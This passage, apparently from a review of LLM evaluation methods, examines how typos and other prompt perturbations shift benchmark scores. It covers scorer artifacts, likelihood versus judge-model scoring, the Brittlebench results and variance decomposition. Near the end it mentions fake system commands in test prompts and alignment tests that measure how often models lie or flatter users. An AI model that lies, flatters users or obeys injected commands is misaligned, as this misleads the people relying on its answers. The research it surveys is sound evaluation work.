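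When the answer changed between two templates, about half of the important interactions changed sign, and fewer than 7 per cent kept their sign and roughly the same size. Most were also unstable when the answer stayed the same. Qin and colleagues see this as fragility that a test of the answers alone would not detect. It may not matter to users, because large internal changes can cancel out and leave the answer just as reliable.

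They also found that interactions among many words were the least stable. The formula may explain part of this, because it combines four scores for a group of two words and 16 for a group of four. If every score shifted independently by a similar amount, the four-word interaction would typically shift twice as much as the two-word one, even if the model handled both equally well.

Qin and colleagues found that, across 50 open models, larger models and instruction-tuned models had lower internal sensitivity. Including solved examples in the prompt also reduced it, and models that use all their weights for every token were generally less sensitive than those that use only some. The instruction-tuning result doesn't necessarily contradict Seleznyov and colleagues' finding that LoRA rarely reduced the spread in scores, because a developer's instruction tuning is usually far more extensive than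 a short round of LoRA, and steadier internal values need not reduce that spread.

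## Typos that raised a score: when the scorer causes the change

Some of a model's apparent sensitivity to its prompts comes from the program that scores its answers. In a small 2026 experiment, researchers tested several of Anthropic's Claude models on BigCodeBench, a benchmark of Python programming tasks, with typos added to the prompts. As the typo rate rose to 16 per cent, Claude Opus's accuracy fell by 9 per cent, while that of Claude Haiku, a smaller model, rose by 22 per cent.

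The researchers don't give a unit for the typo rate. It is probably per character, because at a rate of 16 per cent, half of the 24 words in their sample text contain errors. They put the human typo rate at about 3 per cent, and the models were mostly robust up to that level.

### How the researchers found the cause

Their first idea was that hard-to-read text made Haiku try harder, as difficult fonts are thought to do for students. They had switched off the models' hidden reasoning, so they measured effort by the length of the visible output. But both models wrote less as the typos increased.

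On these programming tasks, typos raised the scores of both Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, but not those of small models from the Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama families. On two other benchmarks, BIG-bench Hard and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), typos lowered Haiku's scores. The gain therefore depended on something about how Haiku answered these programming tasks.

The researchers found the cause of the higher score in the saved outputs. Haiku and Opus often wrote several blocks of code in one reply, and the scorer tested only the last block. As the typo rate rose, Haiku switched from several blocks to a single one about 20 per cent of the time, so the scorer missed fewer of its solutions. When the researchers tested every block, the gain disappeared.

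BigCodeBench's official code extracts the longest block of valid Python, while Inspect Evals, another implementation, takes the first block. The researchers couldn't use either with altered prompts, so they wrote their own scorer. Adjusting that scorer raised Haiku's score from 31 to 53 per cent with no change to the model.

They don't say whether the 9 and 22 per cent are percentage points or relative changes. A relative change fits better for Haiku. If about 20 per cent of its replies switched to one block, the switch could add at most about 20 points, even if all of those replies went from wrong to right. A relative gain of 22 per cent on a score of 31 would be about 7 points.

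Testing every block has its own bias. If a task counts as solved when any block passes, a reply with three blocks gets three chances to pass. This favors clean prompts, because Haiku wrote more blocks on them. A person who copies code from the reply also still has to pick the block that works.

### A gain without any improvement

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 programming tasks, with or without typos in the prompts. Some replies contain only the solution, while others add a second code block that shows how to use it. The scorer tests only the last block, so it marks every two-block reply wrong. The solutions are correct equally often in both kinds of reply.

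| Prompts | One-block replies | Two-block replies | Score from last block | Score from all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50 (30 right) | 50 (30 right) | 30% | 60% |
| Typos, same ability | 70 (42 right) | 30 (18 right) | 42% | 60% |
| Typos, lower ability | 70 (35 right) | 30 (15 right) | 35% | 50% |

In the second row, typos raise the score by 12 points although the model solves the same number of tasks as before. In the third, the share of tasks the model solves falls by 10 points, but its score still rises by five.

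A short formula covers all three rows:

score = r × A + f × (1 − A)

Here A is the share of answers that are actually correct, r is the share of correct answers that the scorer accepts, and f is the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. In the example, f is zero and the typos raise r from 0.5 to 0.7. A perturbation test assumes that r and f are the same in both runs, which may be false if a typo changes the form of the reply.

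The same thing has happened with other edits. In *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026), removing articles, prepositions and similar words from the questions seemed to raise Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, by 5 points. But the scorer had found an answer in only 3.7 per cent of Sonnet's replies to the unedited questions.

When Adeyemi and colleagues told Google's Gemma 4 E4B to answer in a telegraphic style, its score on science and maths questions rose by 35.3 points, while the share of replies the scorer could read rose from 49 to 88 per cent. They therefore don't report a gain over the baseline unless the scorer could read at least 95 per cent of the baseline replies. More than half of their 80 baselines didn't meet that threshold.

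### The case that prompt sensitivity is mostly a scoring fault

*Flaw or Artifact?*, by Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), argues far more broadly that much of the sensitivity reported in template studies comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

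The conventional method for the three multiple-choice benchmarks was likelihood scoring, which could be used only on the four open models. As in Tran's tests, the scorer compares only the probabilities of the answer options. This can go wrong when the template asks for a sentence. One of the 12 templates tells the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will give nearly all the probability to "I" as the first token. At that point, the scorer might find 0.04 per cent for A and 0.03 per cent for B, and record A, even though the model would have gone on to write "I have chosen option B".

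Rigid matching, the usual method for scoring written answers, uses a program to extract the answer and compare its text with a reference. On NarrativeQA, the story questions that HELM also used, the program counts shared words. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", one of the two words matches, so the answer gets half marks.

Hua and colleagues rescored the models with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. It receives the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and only has to check whether the reply matches the reference, not solve the problem.

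Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the templates under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which must be a mistake, because twelve scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points.) Average accuracy was also higher with the judge, which suggests that likelihood scoring had missed right answers.

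Older models showed the same pattern. The standard deviation for Llama 2 7B fell from 14.1 to 1.8 points with the judge, so the improvement doesn't depend on newer models being more robust.

The model rankings also became more stable. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between rankings under different templates, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

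| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The third column is the fair comparison for the multiple-choice benchmarks, because adding three commercial models that are clearly stronger than most of the others makes any ranking look steadier. Among the four open models, GPQA's correlation was only 0.50. Swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of four lowers the correlation to 0.8, so the order often changed by more than one such swap.

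On MATH, unlike the other benchmarks, the conventional scorer was as stable as the judge. It extracts a clearly marked final answer and uses algebra software to check whether two expressions are equal. The instability elsewhere therefore comes from crude scoring rules, not from rule-based scoring in general.

Likelihood scoring is sometimes the more stable method. Seleznyov and colleagues found larger spreads when models wrote their answers than when they were scored by likelihood. Their prompts contained solved examples, which show the model where the answer goes and what form it takes. The multiple-choice templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* have no such examples and ask for replies in several forms, which probably made the comparison of options less reliable.

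### Answers that still changed

Three students marked a sample of the replies by hand, covering 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Hua and colleagues stress that 73 per cent of these questions got the same mark every time. On the other 80 of the 300 questions, the same model was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, this happened with nearly half the questions. Because people marked the replies instead of a pattern-matching program, these are changes in the answers themselves, although some might also appear if the same prompt were run 12 times. A steady average can hide these changes, as with Tran's confusable words.

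Typos also lower scores in ways that are hard to attribute to the scorer. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, perturbed 10 per cent of the words in four benchmarks and used the same scorer throughout. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5 9B scored 84.5 per cent on clean text, 84.0 with filler words such as "um", 70.6 with keyboard slips and 56.9 with swapped letters. Across the four benchmarks, keyboard slips lowered GPT-5.4's score by 9.3 points with reasoning off and by 14.7 with it on.

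The filler words are a useful control because they show that not every edit disrupts the scoring. But typos might change the form of the reply in a way that filler words don't, as they did with Haiku, which matters because this scorer looks for the final number after a fixed marker. Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score fell from 69.8 to 42.0 per cent with swapped letters in the main experiment, but only from 69.4 to 68.2 per cent in a smaller one with 500 questions and the same typo rate. The difference between the two drops is too large to be chance. A first step in explaining it would be to compare how often the scorer failed to find an answer in each experiment.

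More tolerant scoring doesn't remove every loss. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) expanded 100 school maths problems into 4,473 tests and accepted any number within 0.1 per cent of the right answer. The stronger models handled typos, rewording and new layouts well, which supports Hua and colleagues. But GPT-4o mini scored below 80 per cent of its baseline when the problem contained irrelevant or padded text, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. All four models fell below that level when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, though the harsher ones, such as fake system commands, are more like attacks than ordinary variation.

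Changing the output format can also affect the reasoning itself. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 80.7 per cent on hard maths problems when it answered in detailed prose and 52.5 per cent when it had to answer in JSON, a strict format for passing data between programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89 per cent either way. The study attributes Haiku's lower score in JSON to having to reason and produce valid JSON at the same time.

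### What a judging model can hide

A judge that accepted every reply would make any model look perfectly robust. More realistic errors have a milder version of the same effect. If the judge makes errors at the same rate in both runs, the formula above gives:

measured drop = (r − f) × true drop

A judge that accepts 98 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones would shrink a true drop of 10 points to 8.8. If it accepted half of the wrong answers, the drop would shrink to 4.8. This could explain some of the fall in spread that Hua and colleagues report, but probably not much of it. Their judge's verdicts closely matched the students' on every benchmark except NarrativeQA, where the students often disagreed with one another too.

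The risk is greater when the judge has no reference answer. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), Qwen3 judges rated solutions to research-level maths problems on a scale of 1 to 10 and gave most of them scores close to 10, which makes it hard to tell good solutions from bad ones.

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring methods on the outputs of 36 models. The table shows how often each method's verdict matched that of a large judging model, which agreed with human markers 97.5 per cent of the time.

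| Scorer | MMLU | MATH | CoQA (questions about a passage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | 88.1% | 73.3% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B as judge | 50.2% | 58.7% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3 14B as judge | 98.6% | 93.6% | 80.9% |
| Small model trained to mark answers | 98.5% | 93.7% | 88.2% |

A weak judge can therefore be much worse than the pattern matching it replaces, and even a strong judge's verdicts may depend on how its instructions are worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded judging prompts with very little change in meaning, and agreement between the verdicts ranged from a kappa of 0.0 (no better than chance) to 0.7 (fairly good). The choice of judge also mattered in *Flaw or Artifact?*, where Gemini's scores on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 2.0 points when Gemini judged the answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o mini did.

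Running the output avoids both judges and text matching. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026), which cites Hua and colleagues, executes each program on fixed numerical tests and requires one strict output language in every condition. The language requirement matters because BigCodeBench also runs code, yet Haiku's false gain there arose before any code ran.

### When the format is part of the job

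Lenient scoring is suitable for testing whether a model knows the answer, but it can be wrong for predicting whether a product will work. If a booking system accepts only a date, a reply of "Certainly! The date is 4 May" will fail even if the date is correct. A typo that makes such replies more common therefore harms the product, even if a judging model would mark them all correct.

Formatting faults can also hide other faults. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) tested nine model configurations that had to return data in a prescribed form. The most common failure was wrapping the data in the marks that chat programs use to display code. Removing the wrapper often revealed another fault, such as text that was too long or didn't match the required pattern. A tester who treated the wrapper as harmless would have missed the second fault.

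It makes sense to publish both a strict score and a lenient one. For Haiku, a lenient score suits a programmer who reads the whole reply, and a score based on the last code block suits software that runs that block automatically.

### Finding the cause of a surprising change

A tester should first read the outputs whose scores flipped, including those that went from wrong to right. Twenty or thirty in each direction are often enough to reveal a common fault. Hiding which prompt produced each reply helps, because a reader who expects typos to do harm may judge those replies more harshly. Some flips will have nothing to do with the model's ability. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* describes how companies that host models can return empty or cut-off replies, which a scorer may count as wrong answers.

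The next check is the extraction failure rate, the share of replies in which the scorer finds no answer, in both the clean and perturbed runs. If the scorer fails on 12 per cent of clean replies and 4 per cent of perturbed ones, and counts them as wrong, these failures alone could create a gain of up to 12 points or a loss of up to 4. Sometimes the rate is high enough to make both scores meaningless. *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities* (2025) reports failures on over 90 per cent of Phi-4's replies to GPQA, because a widely used testing program left out the model's chat template and the model tended to return nothing.

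Leaving unreadable replies out of the score can still make typos appear to help. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves them out, after a hand check of 500 replies found that extraction failed on only 1.3 per cent. But about a fifth of those failures were endless repetition, which is a fault in the model, not the scorer. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 clean questions right, but with typos it gets 76 right, gets 14 wrong and repeats itself endlessly on ten. Leaving out those ten would raise its score from 80 to 84 per cent.

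A scorer that rarely fails to find an answer can still score replies incorrectly. Haiku's scorer could find a last block in almost any reply, but that block might be the wrong one to test. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that pattern matching could extract nearly all of Gemma 3 27B's answers about passages, yet it understated the model's accuracy by 28.7 points because correct answers were worded differently from the reference. The tester should therefore also compare reply length and the number of possible answers per reply, with and without typos.

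The last step is to rescore the saved outputs from both runs with a different rule. This takes little compute and adds no sampling noise, because the model doesn't run again.

| Result of rescoring | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The change disappears, and the replies are equally usable | The extraction or matching rule |
| The change appears only under strict rules, and the replies break the requested format | The model follows the format less well |
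| The change appears with one judge but not another | The judging model or its instructions |
| The change stays about the same under every rule | The model's answers |

The tester has to apply each new scoring rule to the clean outputs as well, because the rule can change the baseline score by more than the typos changed the score. Correcting only the run with the surprising score would introduce a new scoring error.

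## Brittlebench: kinds of perturbation compared across eight models

Most of the studies described so far tested a few kinds of edit on different models and questions, so the score drops they report are hard to compare. Brittlebench applies 15 perturbations to the same six benchmarks and tests eight models on the perturbed questions. Romanou and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta or the Swiss university EPFL, published it in March 2026 and later revised it.

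The revision changed many of the figures. Qwen3 32B's average score on clean questions, for example, rose from 54.8 to 81.5 per cent. In the March version, the scorer compared the probabilities that the open models gave to the answer options. The revision describes a procedure in which a model can reason first and then writes its answer inside a pair of tags. This change probably explains most of the rise. The clean scores of the two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, didn't change. They may come from the March runs, in which both models had to reply with a single letter, so comparisons between the open and commercial models need some caution.

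### The four groups and their settings

The open models are Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, and Qwen3 4B, 8B and 32B. The six benchmarks, all multiple-choice, are MMLU, ARC, GPQA, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), MathQA (maths word problems) and LogiQA (logical reasoning about short passages).

| Group | Perturbations | Default setting |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, deleted stop words, spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces, merged words, split words | Typos: probability 0.5 per word. Extra spaces: 0.1 per character, one to ten spaces. Merges and splits: 0.3 per word |
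| Prompt padding | Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at both ends | Five characters at each end |
| Context augmentation | A persona, an emotional plea, an added paraphrase that explains the question | None listed |
| Paraphrasing | New vocabulary, new grammar, free rewording | Written by GPT-4o |

Brittlebench adds typos to each word with a probability of 0.5, so about ten words in a 20-word question contain them. Zhao and colleagues treated even 40 per cent as a stress test, so Brittlebench's results don't estimate how much ordinary typos reduce model performance.

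The extra-space setting may also be harsher than the main text of the March version suggests. The text describes adding spaces between words, but the setting is the probability of adding a space after each character. If that includes letters inside words, about a third of five-letter words would be split.

Brittlebench's published settings don't include a random seed. The typos come from AugLy, a library for altering text and other media, and its documentation shows a seed option for some of its text tools. Tran compares perturber's edits with those of Brittlebench's released code for a given seed, which suggests that a tester can make the code repeat its edits. But the published runs may not have used a fixed seed. Anyone trying to recreate the prompts would have to look for one in the released code or ask for the saved texts.

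### How much each group lowered the scores

The revision's main results give the largest drop and the range of scores for each group. The table shows the largest drop for five of the models, in percentage points, with the average drop for the whole group, calculated from the paper's separate results, in brackets. The prompts contained no solved examples.

| Model | Clean score | Word-level | Padding | Context | Paraphrasing |
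|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 (3.2) | 1.9 (−0.2) | 1.6 (1.0) | 0.4 (0.1) |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 (5.5) | 0.8 (0.0) | 4.8 (4.3) | 5.7 (5.0) |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 (2.5) | 5.4 (4.0) | 0.8 (0.5) | 0.5 (0.4) |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 (2.7) | 16.5 (6.0) | 1.0 (0.3) | 0.6 (0.4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 (5.8) | 21.6 (9.5) | 14.8 (5.2) | 0.0 (−2.6) |

The largest drop in each group overstates the harm a typical edit does. It also tends to make the smaller groups look less harmful, because the word-level group has six kinds of edit and the others have three. It can also hide improvements. All three kinds of paraphrase raised Llama 3.1 8B's score, by 1.8 to 3.2 points, but the published drop is zero.

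A group's name can also be misleading. Qwen3 8B's loss from padding came mostly from quotation marks. It lost 16.5 points when the question had five quotation marks at each end, 1.6 points with line breaks and none with spaces. Llama 3.1 70B, however, lost between 6.3 and 10.5 points with each of the three kinds of padding.

Among the word-level edits, typos lowered every model's score by 4.3 to 9.3 points, and deleting stop words lowered it by 4.6 to 8.3. Larger models in the same family lost slightly less to typos. The drop was 9.3 points for Qwen3 4B and 7.5 for Qwen3 32B, and 9.3 for Llama 3.1 8B and 7.1 for the 70B version. Spaces around punctuation lowered no model's score by more than 1.1 points, except GPT-5's.

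A smaller test on three of the benchmarks suggests that padding also lowers scores for models outside the Llama and Qwen families. The largest drop from padding was 17.7 points for an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, 16.6 for Gemma 3 4B and 8.0 for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. All three lost fewer points to word-level edits.

Including solved examples in the prompt gave little protection against perturbations. It lowered the unperturbed scores of five of the six open models and sometimes made the drop from perturbation much larger. With examples, Qwen3 32B lost 18.3 points to typos instead of 7.5, and Qwen3 8B lost 27.3 points to quotation marks instead of 16.5.

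Romanou and colleagues calculated 95 per cent intervals by resampling the six benchmarks with replacement 10,000 times. The interval for the largest word-level drop is 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. These overlap too much to show which model handles word-level edits better. The intervals also leave out uncertainty from the choice of random edits and from variation in the models' answers, because each perturbation used one set of edits and the models answered each prompt only once.

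### Drops that the edits may not have caused

GPT-5 scored 74.0 per cent on the clean questions and between 73.2 and 74.8 with padding. It scored about 65 with typos and deleted stop words, and between 68.3 and 70.4 with the other ten perturbations. Those ten range from a space beside a comma to a complete rewording, so it would be odd if they all did nearly the same amount of harm.

Alternatively, some setting, or the scorer, may have differed between the two sets of runs. The correct baseline for the lower cluster would then be about 70 per cent. Typos would have lowered GPT-5's score by about 5 points instead of 9, and most of the other edits would have hardly lowered it. Rerunning the clean questions alongside each set of perturbed ones would show which explanation is right.

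GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, which saves computing time. Romanou and colleagues therefore regard its perturbed scores as a lower bound on what it can do. More reasoning would not necessarily shrink the drop in its scores, though. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 lost more points to keyboard slips with reasoning on than with it off.

Wrong answers alone are unlikely to explain some of Llama 3.1 8B's low scores. Random guessing would score roughly 25 per cent on most of these benchmarks, but the model scored 10.7 per cent with solved examples and quotation marks in the prompt. It probably often failed to put an answer between the tags, leaving the scorer nothing to mark. Its large drops from padding and personas may therefore be partly failures to follow the answer format. The share of unreadable replies in each run would show how much these failures contributed.

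The same question arises in a further test on two benchmarks where models write out their answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model and benchmark | Clean | Word-level | Padding | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, HumanEval (programming) | 37.2 | 0.9 | 30.7 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, HumanEval | 47.6 | 1.8 | 36.8 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3 32B, GSM8K (school maths) | 65.1 | 50.2 | 20.5 | 53.7 |
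| Llama 3.3 70B, GSM8K | 53.8 | 50.5 | 49.2 | 65.6 |

Word-level edits cut both models' HumanEval scores to almost zero because the models copied the errors into their programs. After a perturbation split words in the prompt, one model wrote "numbe r" where the program needed "number", and the code couldn't run. HumanEval's prompts contain code, where a space inside a name matters, so these edits arguably changed the task. The drop is therefore weak evidence of how the models handle misspelt English.

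On GSM8K, extra context appears to have raised Llama 3.3 70B's score by 11.8 points. But the model scored only 53.8 per cent on the clean prompts, while Zhu and colleagues measured 69.8 per cent for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on the same benchmark. The scorer may have missed many correct answers on the clean prompts, as happened with Claude Haiku's programs.

### Changes in the ranking

Applying one perturbation to one benchmark changed the order of the six open models in 63 per cent of cases. The order counts as changed if only one of the 15 pairs of models swaps places, so the figure does not mean that any given pair swaps that often. Tran's summary of this as a reversal between two models in 63 per cent of cases could be read that way.

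The Spearman correlation with the clean ranking measures how much a perturbation reordered the models. Without solved examples, it averaged 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos, 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks. For comparison, swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six models gives 0.94, and moving the first model to fourth place gives 0.66. The rankings changed less with solved examples, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.97.

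Averaging over the benchmarks also makes the ranking more stable. In the revised results without solved examples, six of the 15 perturbations changed the order of the six average scores. None of the word-level edits, including typos and deleted stop words, changed it. All three paraphrases moved Llama 3.1 70B above Llama 3.3 70B, which had led by only 1.7 points on the clean questions. A reader choosing between models with a large gap in average score therefore has less reason to worry than the 63 per cent figure suggests.

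The 63 per cent figure and the correlations are also the same as in the March version, even though the open models' scores changed considerably between versions. These figures may therefore come from the earlier runs.

### More than one perturbation

Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of perturbations in sequence to MMLU questions and tested Qwen3 8B on the results. The worst pairs lowered its accuracy by up to about 45 per cent, far more than any single perturbation. The second perturbation rarely offset the drop from the first. Reversing the order could give a very different drop, as expected if the second perturbation alters text that the first added or broke.

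Two edits can cause a large combined drop without making each other worse. If one edit turns 20 per cent of a model's right answers into wrong ones, and another independently does the same to 10 per cent, then 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, of the right answers remain. Only a result clearly below 72 per cent would show that the edits compound each other. The 45 per cent is the worst result among many pairs, for one model on one benchmark, so it doesn't represent the usual effect of messy text.

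A related experiment tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with increasing amounts of one perturbation at a time. More typos lowered accuracy fairly steadily. Adding more spaces and line breaks did little harm, but adding more quotation marks caused sharp drops. A tester can therefore estimate the effect of an intermediate typo rate from a few measurements, but would have to test each amount of such padding separately.

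### A small gain from step-by-step reasoning

A model that works through a question in writing may recover the intended word from a misspelling. To test this, the researchers ran Claude Opus 4.5 with and without step-by-step reasoning on clean questions and on versions with three kinds of word-level edits: typos, deleted stop words and extra spaces.

| | Clean | Perturbed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
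| Without reasoning | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 |
| With reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 |

Reasoning reduced the drop by 0.41 points, or about a seventh. In a regression that controls for benchmark and perturbation, the reduction is 0.7 or 0.8 points, with a p-value of about 0.005. The p-value is only a rough guide because the regression doesn't account for the same questions appearing several times. Both estimates exclude questions where the scorer couldn't find an answer in the reasoned reply. If typos made such failures more common, the true reduction would be smaller.

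Reasoning did more for accuracy in general. Across 83,870 questions, it turned 3,413 wrong answers into right ones and 1,454 right answers into wrong ones. (That is a net gain of 2.3 points, larger than either gain in the table, so the two analyses must cover different selections of questions.)

Romanou and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only when the perturbation hasn't damaged the reasoning. GPT-5 rated Claude's reasoning on a scale of 0 to 100, and the average fell by 2 to 3 points when the prompts contained errors. Correct answers also tended to follow better-rated reasoning. GPT-5 was told to ignore whether the answer was right, but it had the correct answer while rating and may have given higher marks to reasoning that reached it. The ratings are therefore weak evidence for the explanation.

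### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

A model's scores vary because some questions are harder than others and because it may answer one version of a question correctly and another incorrectly. Brittlebench separates these two sources of variation with a formula from basic statistics.

Each answer gets a mark of 1 or 0. Let pᵢ be the share of versions of question i that the model answers correctly, and let p be the average of pᵢ over all questions, which is the model's overall accuracy. The variance of marks that are all 1 or 0 is p − p². Adding and subtracting the average of pᵢ² splits this into two parts:

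p − p² = [average of pᵢ² − p²] + [average of pᵢ − pᵢ²]

The first part is the variance of the pᵢ, which measures how much the questions differ in difficulty. The second is the average variance within a question, which measures sensitivity to the prompt. A question adds nothing to the second part if the model gets every version right or every version wrong, and adds most if the model gets half the versions right. The prompt share is the second part divided by the total variance.

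Suppose two models each answer four questions in five versions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rate on each question | 1, 1, 0.6, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0.8 |
| Accuracy | 65% | 95% |
| Total variance | 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275 | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 |
| Part due to the prompt | (0.6 × 0.4)/4 = 0.06 | (0.8 × 0.2)/4 = 0.04 |
| Part due to the questions | 0.1675 | 0.0075 |
| Prompt share | 26% | 84% |

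Model B is more reliable than model A, although its prompt share is much higher. It fails on one of its 20 prompts, while model A fails on seven, and its answers depend less on the version in absolute terms (0.04 against 0.06). Its share is high because it can do all four questions, so there is almost no difference in difficulty between them, and its small amount of instability is divided by a very small total.

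A model that guesses at random can also have a high prompt share. On four-option questions, its accuracy is about 25 per cent on every question, so nearly all the variance lies within questions. A prompt share of 84 per cent could therefore come from an excellent model or a useless one, and testers who publish the share should also report the accuracy and the prompt variance.

The same caution applies to the results. In the March version, the prompt share was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. On MMLU and GPQA, it was more than half across all the models. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation: many models have reached a similar level on these benchmarks, so robustness becomes the main difference between them. Saturation would work as it does for model B. Guessing is another possible explanation on GPQA, whose science questions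 are very hard.

Part of what the formula assigns to the prompt may come from variation between runs of the same prompt. Model B's single failure, for instance, might have occurred on any of the five versions in another run. A fuller version of the formula has a third term for this variation, but it can't be separated from the prompt's effect with only one run of each version. Romanou and colleagues therefore describe their prompt figure as an upper bound.

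The share also depends on which perturbations the tester includes, because harsher ones raise it. Readers can therefore use the scores to compare models tested on the same 15 perturbations, but not as fixed properties of a model. The scores also miss some instability because they ignore changes from one wrong answer to another.

### Two ways to ask whether the meaning survived

All these results rest on the assumption that the perturbed questions still have the same answers. GPT-5 classified 99.8 per cent of 2,400 edited questions as keeping the information needed to reach the original answer. In perturber's check, a judging model classified only 74 per cent of word-level edits as keeping the same meaning. The first check measured whether the answer could still be reached and the second whether the meaning stayed the same, and a few examples show the difference.

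| Edit | Is the correct answer the same? | Is the meaning the same? |
|---|---|---|
| "describes" becomes "decsribes" | Yes | Yes |
| "Which of the following" becomes "Which off the following" | Yes | Doubtful, if the judge reads it literally |
| "How many letters are in 'color'?" becomes "How many letters are in 'colour'?" | No, it changes from five to six | Yes, since both spellings name the same thing |

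The first criterion is the right one for a benchmark with fixed answers, because a model should be marked down only if the expected answer is still correct. The second is more useful for open requests, which have no answer key.

The edits and texts differed as well. Brittlebench's check covered typos, deleted stop words, merges and splits on questions from six benchmarks. The word-level family in perturber has 15 members, including synonyms and confusable words, which are more likely to alter the meaning. Tran applied them to only six texts, so the 74 per cent figure rests on about 90 pairs at most. The judge did detect real changes, finding the same meaning only 15 per cent of the time when perturbations deliberately altered the content. But the 74 per cent figure doesn't imply that a quarter of Brittlebench's questions are faulty.

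The 99.8 per cent figure comes from GPT-5's judgements and may be too high, though. The paper doesn't give the corresponding figure for its three human experts, but they agreed with one another on 89 per cent of the pairs they judged. Each disagreement on this yes-or-no question means one expert rejected the edit, so the experts must have rejected several per cent of the pairs on average, compared with GPT-5's 0.2 per cent. GPT-5 may be better than people at working out what a damaged question was meant to ask.

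The difference could greatly affect how much of the drop in accuracy is due to unanswerable questions. If 6 per cent of the edited questions had become unanswerable, and Claude's accuracy on them fell from 78.6 per cent to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, its overall score would fall by 3.2 points, as much as it lost on average to the four kinds of edit in the check. If only 0.2 per cent were unanswerable, they would explain 0.1 points. Publishing the experts' verdicts for each pair would let others recalculate the drops without the rejected questions.

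The researchers checked the other groups differently. Human raters gave GPT-4o's paraphrases 4 or 5 out of 5 in about 98 per cent of cases. For all the perturbations except paraphrasing, the researchers also used a separate model to turn the original and edited questions into vectors. The average cosine similarity was 0.96, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Tran argues against relying on this kind of measure because, in perturber's tests, it tended to rise and fall with the judge's verdicts and so added little independent evidence. Tran instead paired the judge with edit distance, which counts the characters changed, because a verdict of "same meaning" is informative only if the text has changed noticeably.

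## Alignment tests and medical advice under changed wording

Unlike most of the tests described so far, tests of honesty, flattery or medical advice often have no answer key, so the baseline is a rate of behaviour, such as the share of replies in which a model lies. If a model lies in 30 per cent of its replies to the original prompts and 20 per cent after a rewording, the original rate depended partly on the wording. The model hasn't improved, because it is the same model. A rise to 40 per cent would also show that the rate depends on wording.

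It is also harder to decide whether an edit is harmless, because the tester has to judge whether a sensible person would respond differently to the new prompt.

| Change | Example | Should the response change? |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | "I have a rash" becomes "I have a rahs" | No |
| Gender cue | A man with a sprained ankle becomes a woman with one | No, but it might for a condition that differs by sex |
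| Uncertain wording | "I took two tablets" becomes "I think I took two tablets, maybe" | Possibly, because the dose is now in doubt |
| Hypothetical framing | "Is my essay good?" becomes "Suppose someone showed you this essay. Is it good?" | The tone might, but the verdict shouldn't |
| Opposite question | "Does this drug work?" becomes "Does this drug not work?" | "Yes" becomes "no", but the conclusion about the drug stays the same |

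### Three alignment tests with 26 variations

Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In mid-2026, a small group on an AI safety course spent five days studying how much wording affects the results of such tests. They ran 14 models on three tests, which measured honesty, attempts to persuade the user, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of each base prompt, including changes to formatting, tone and framing as well as added typos, and other models judged the replies.

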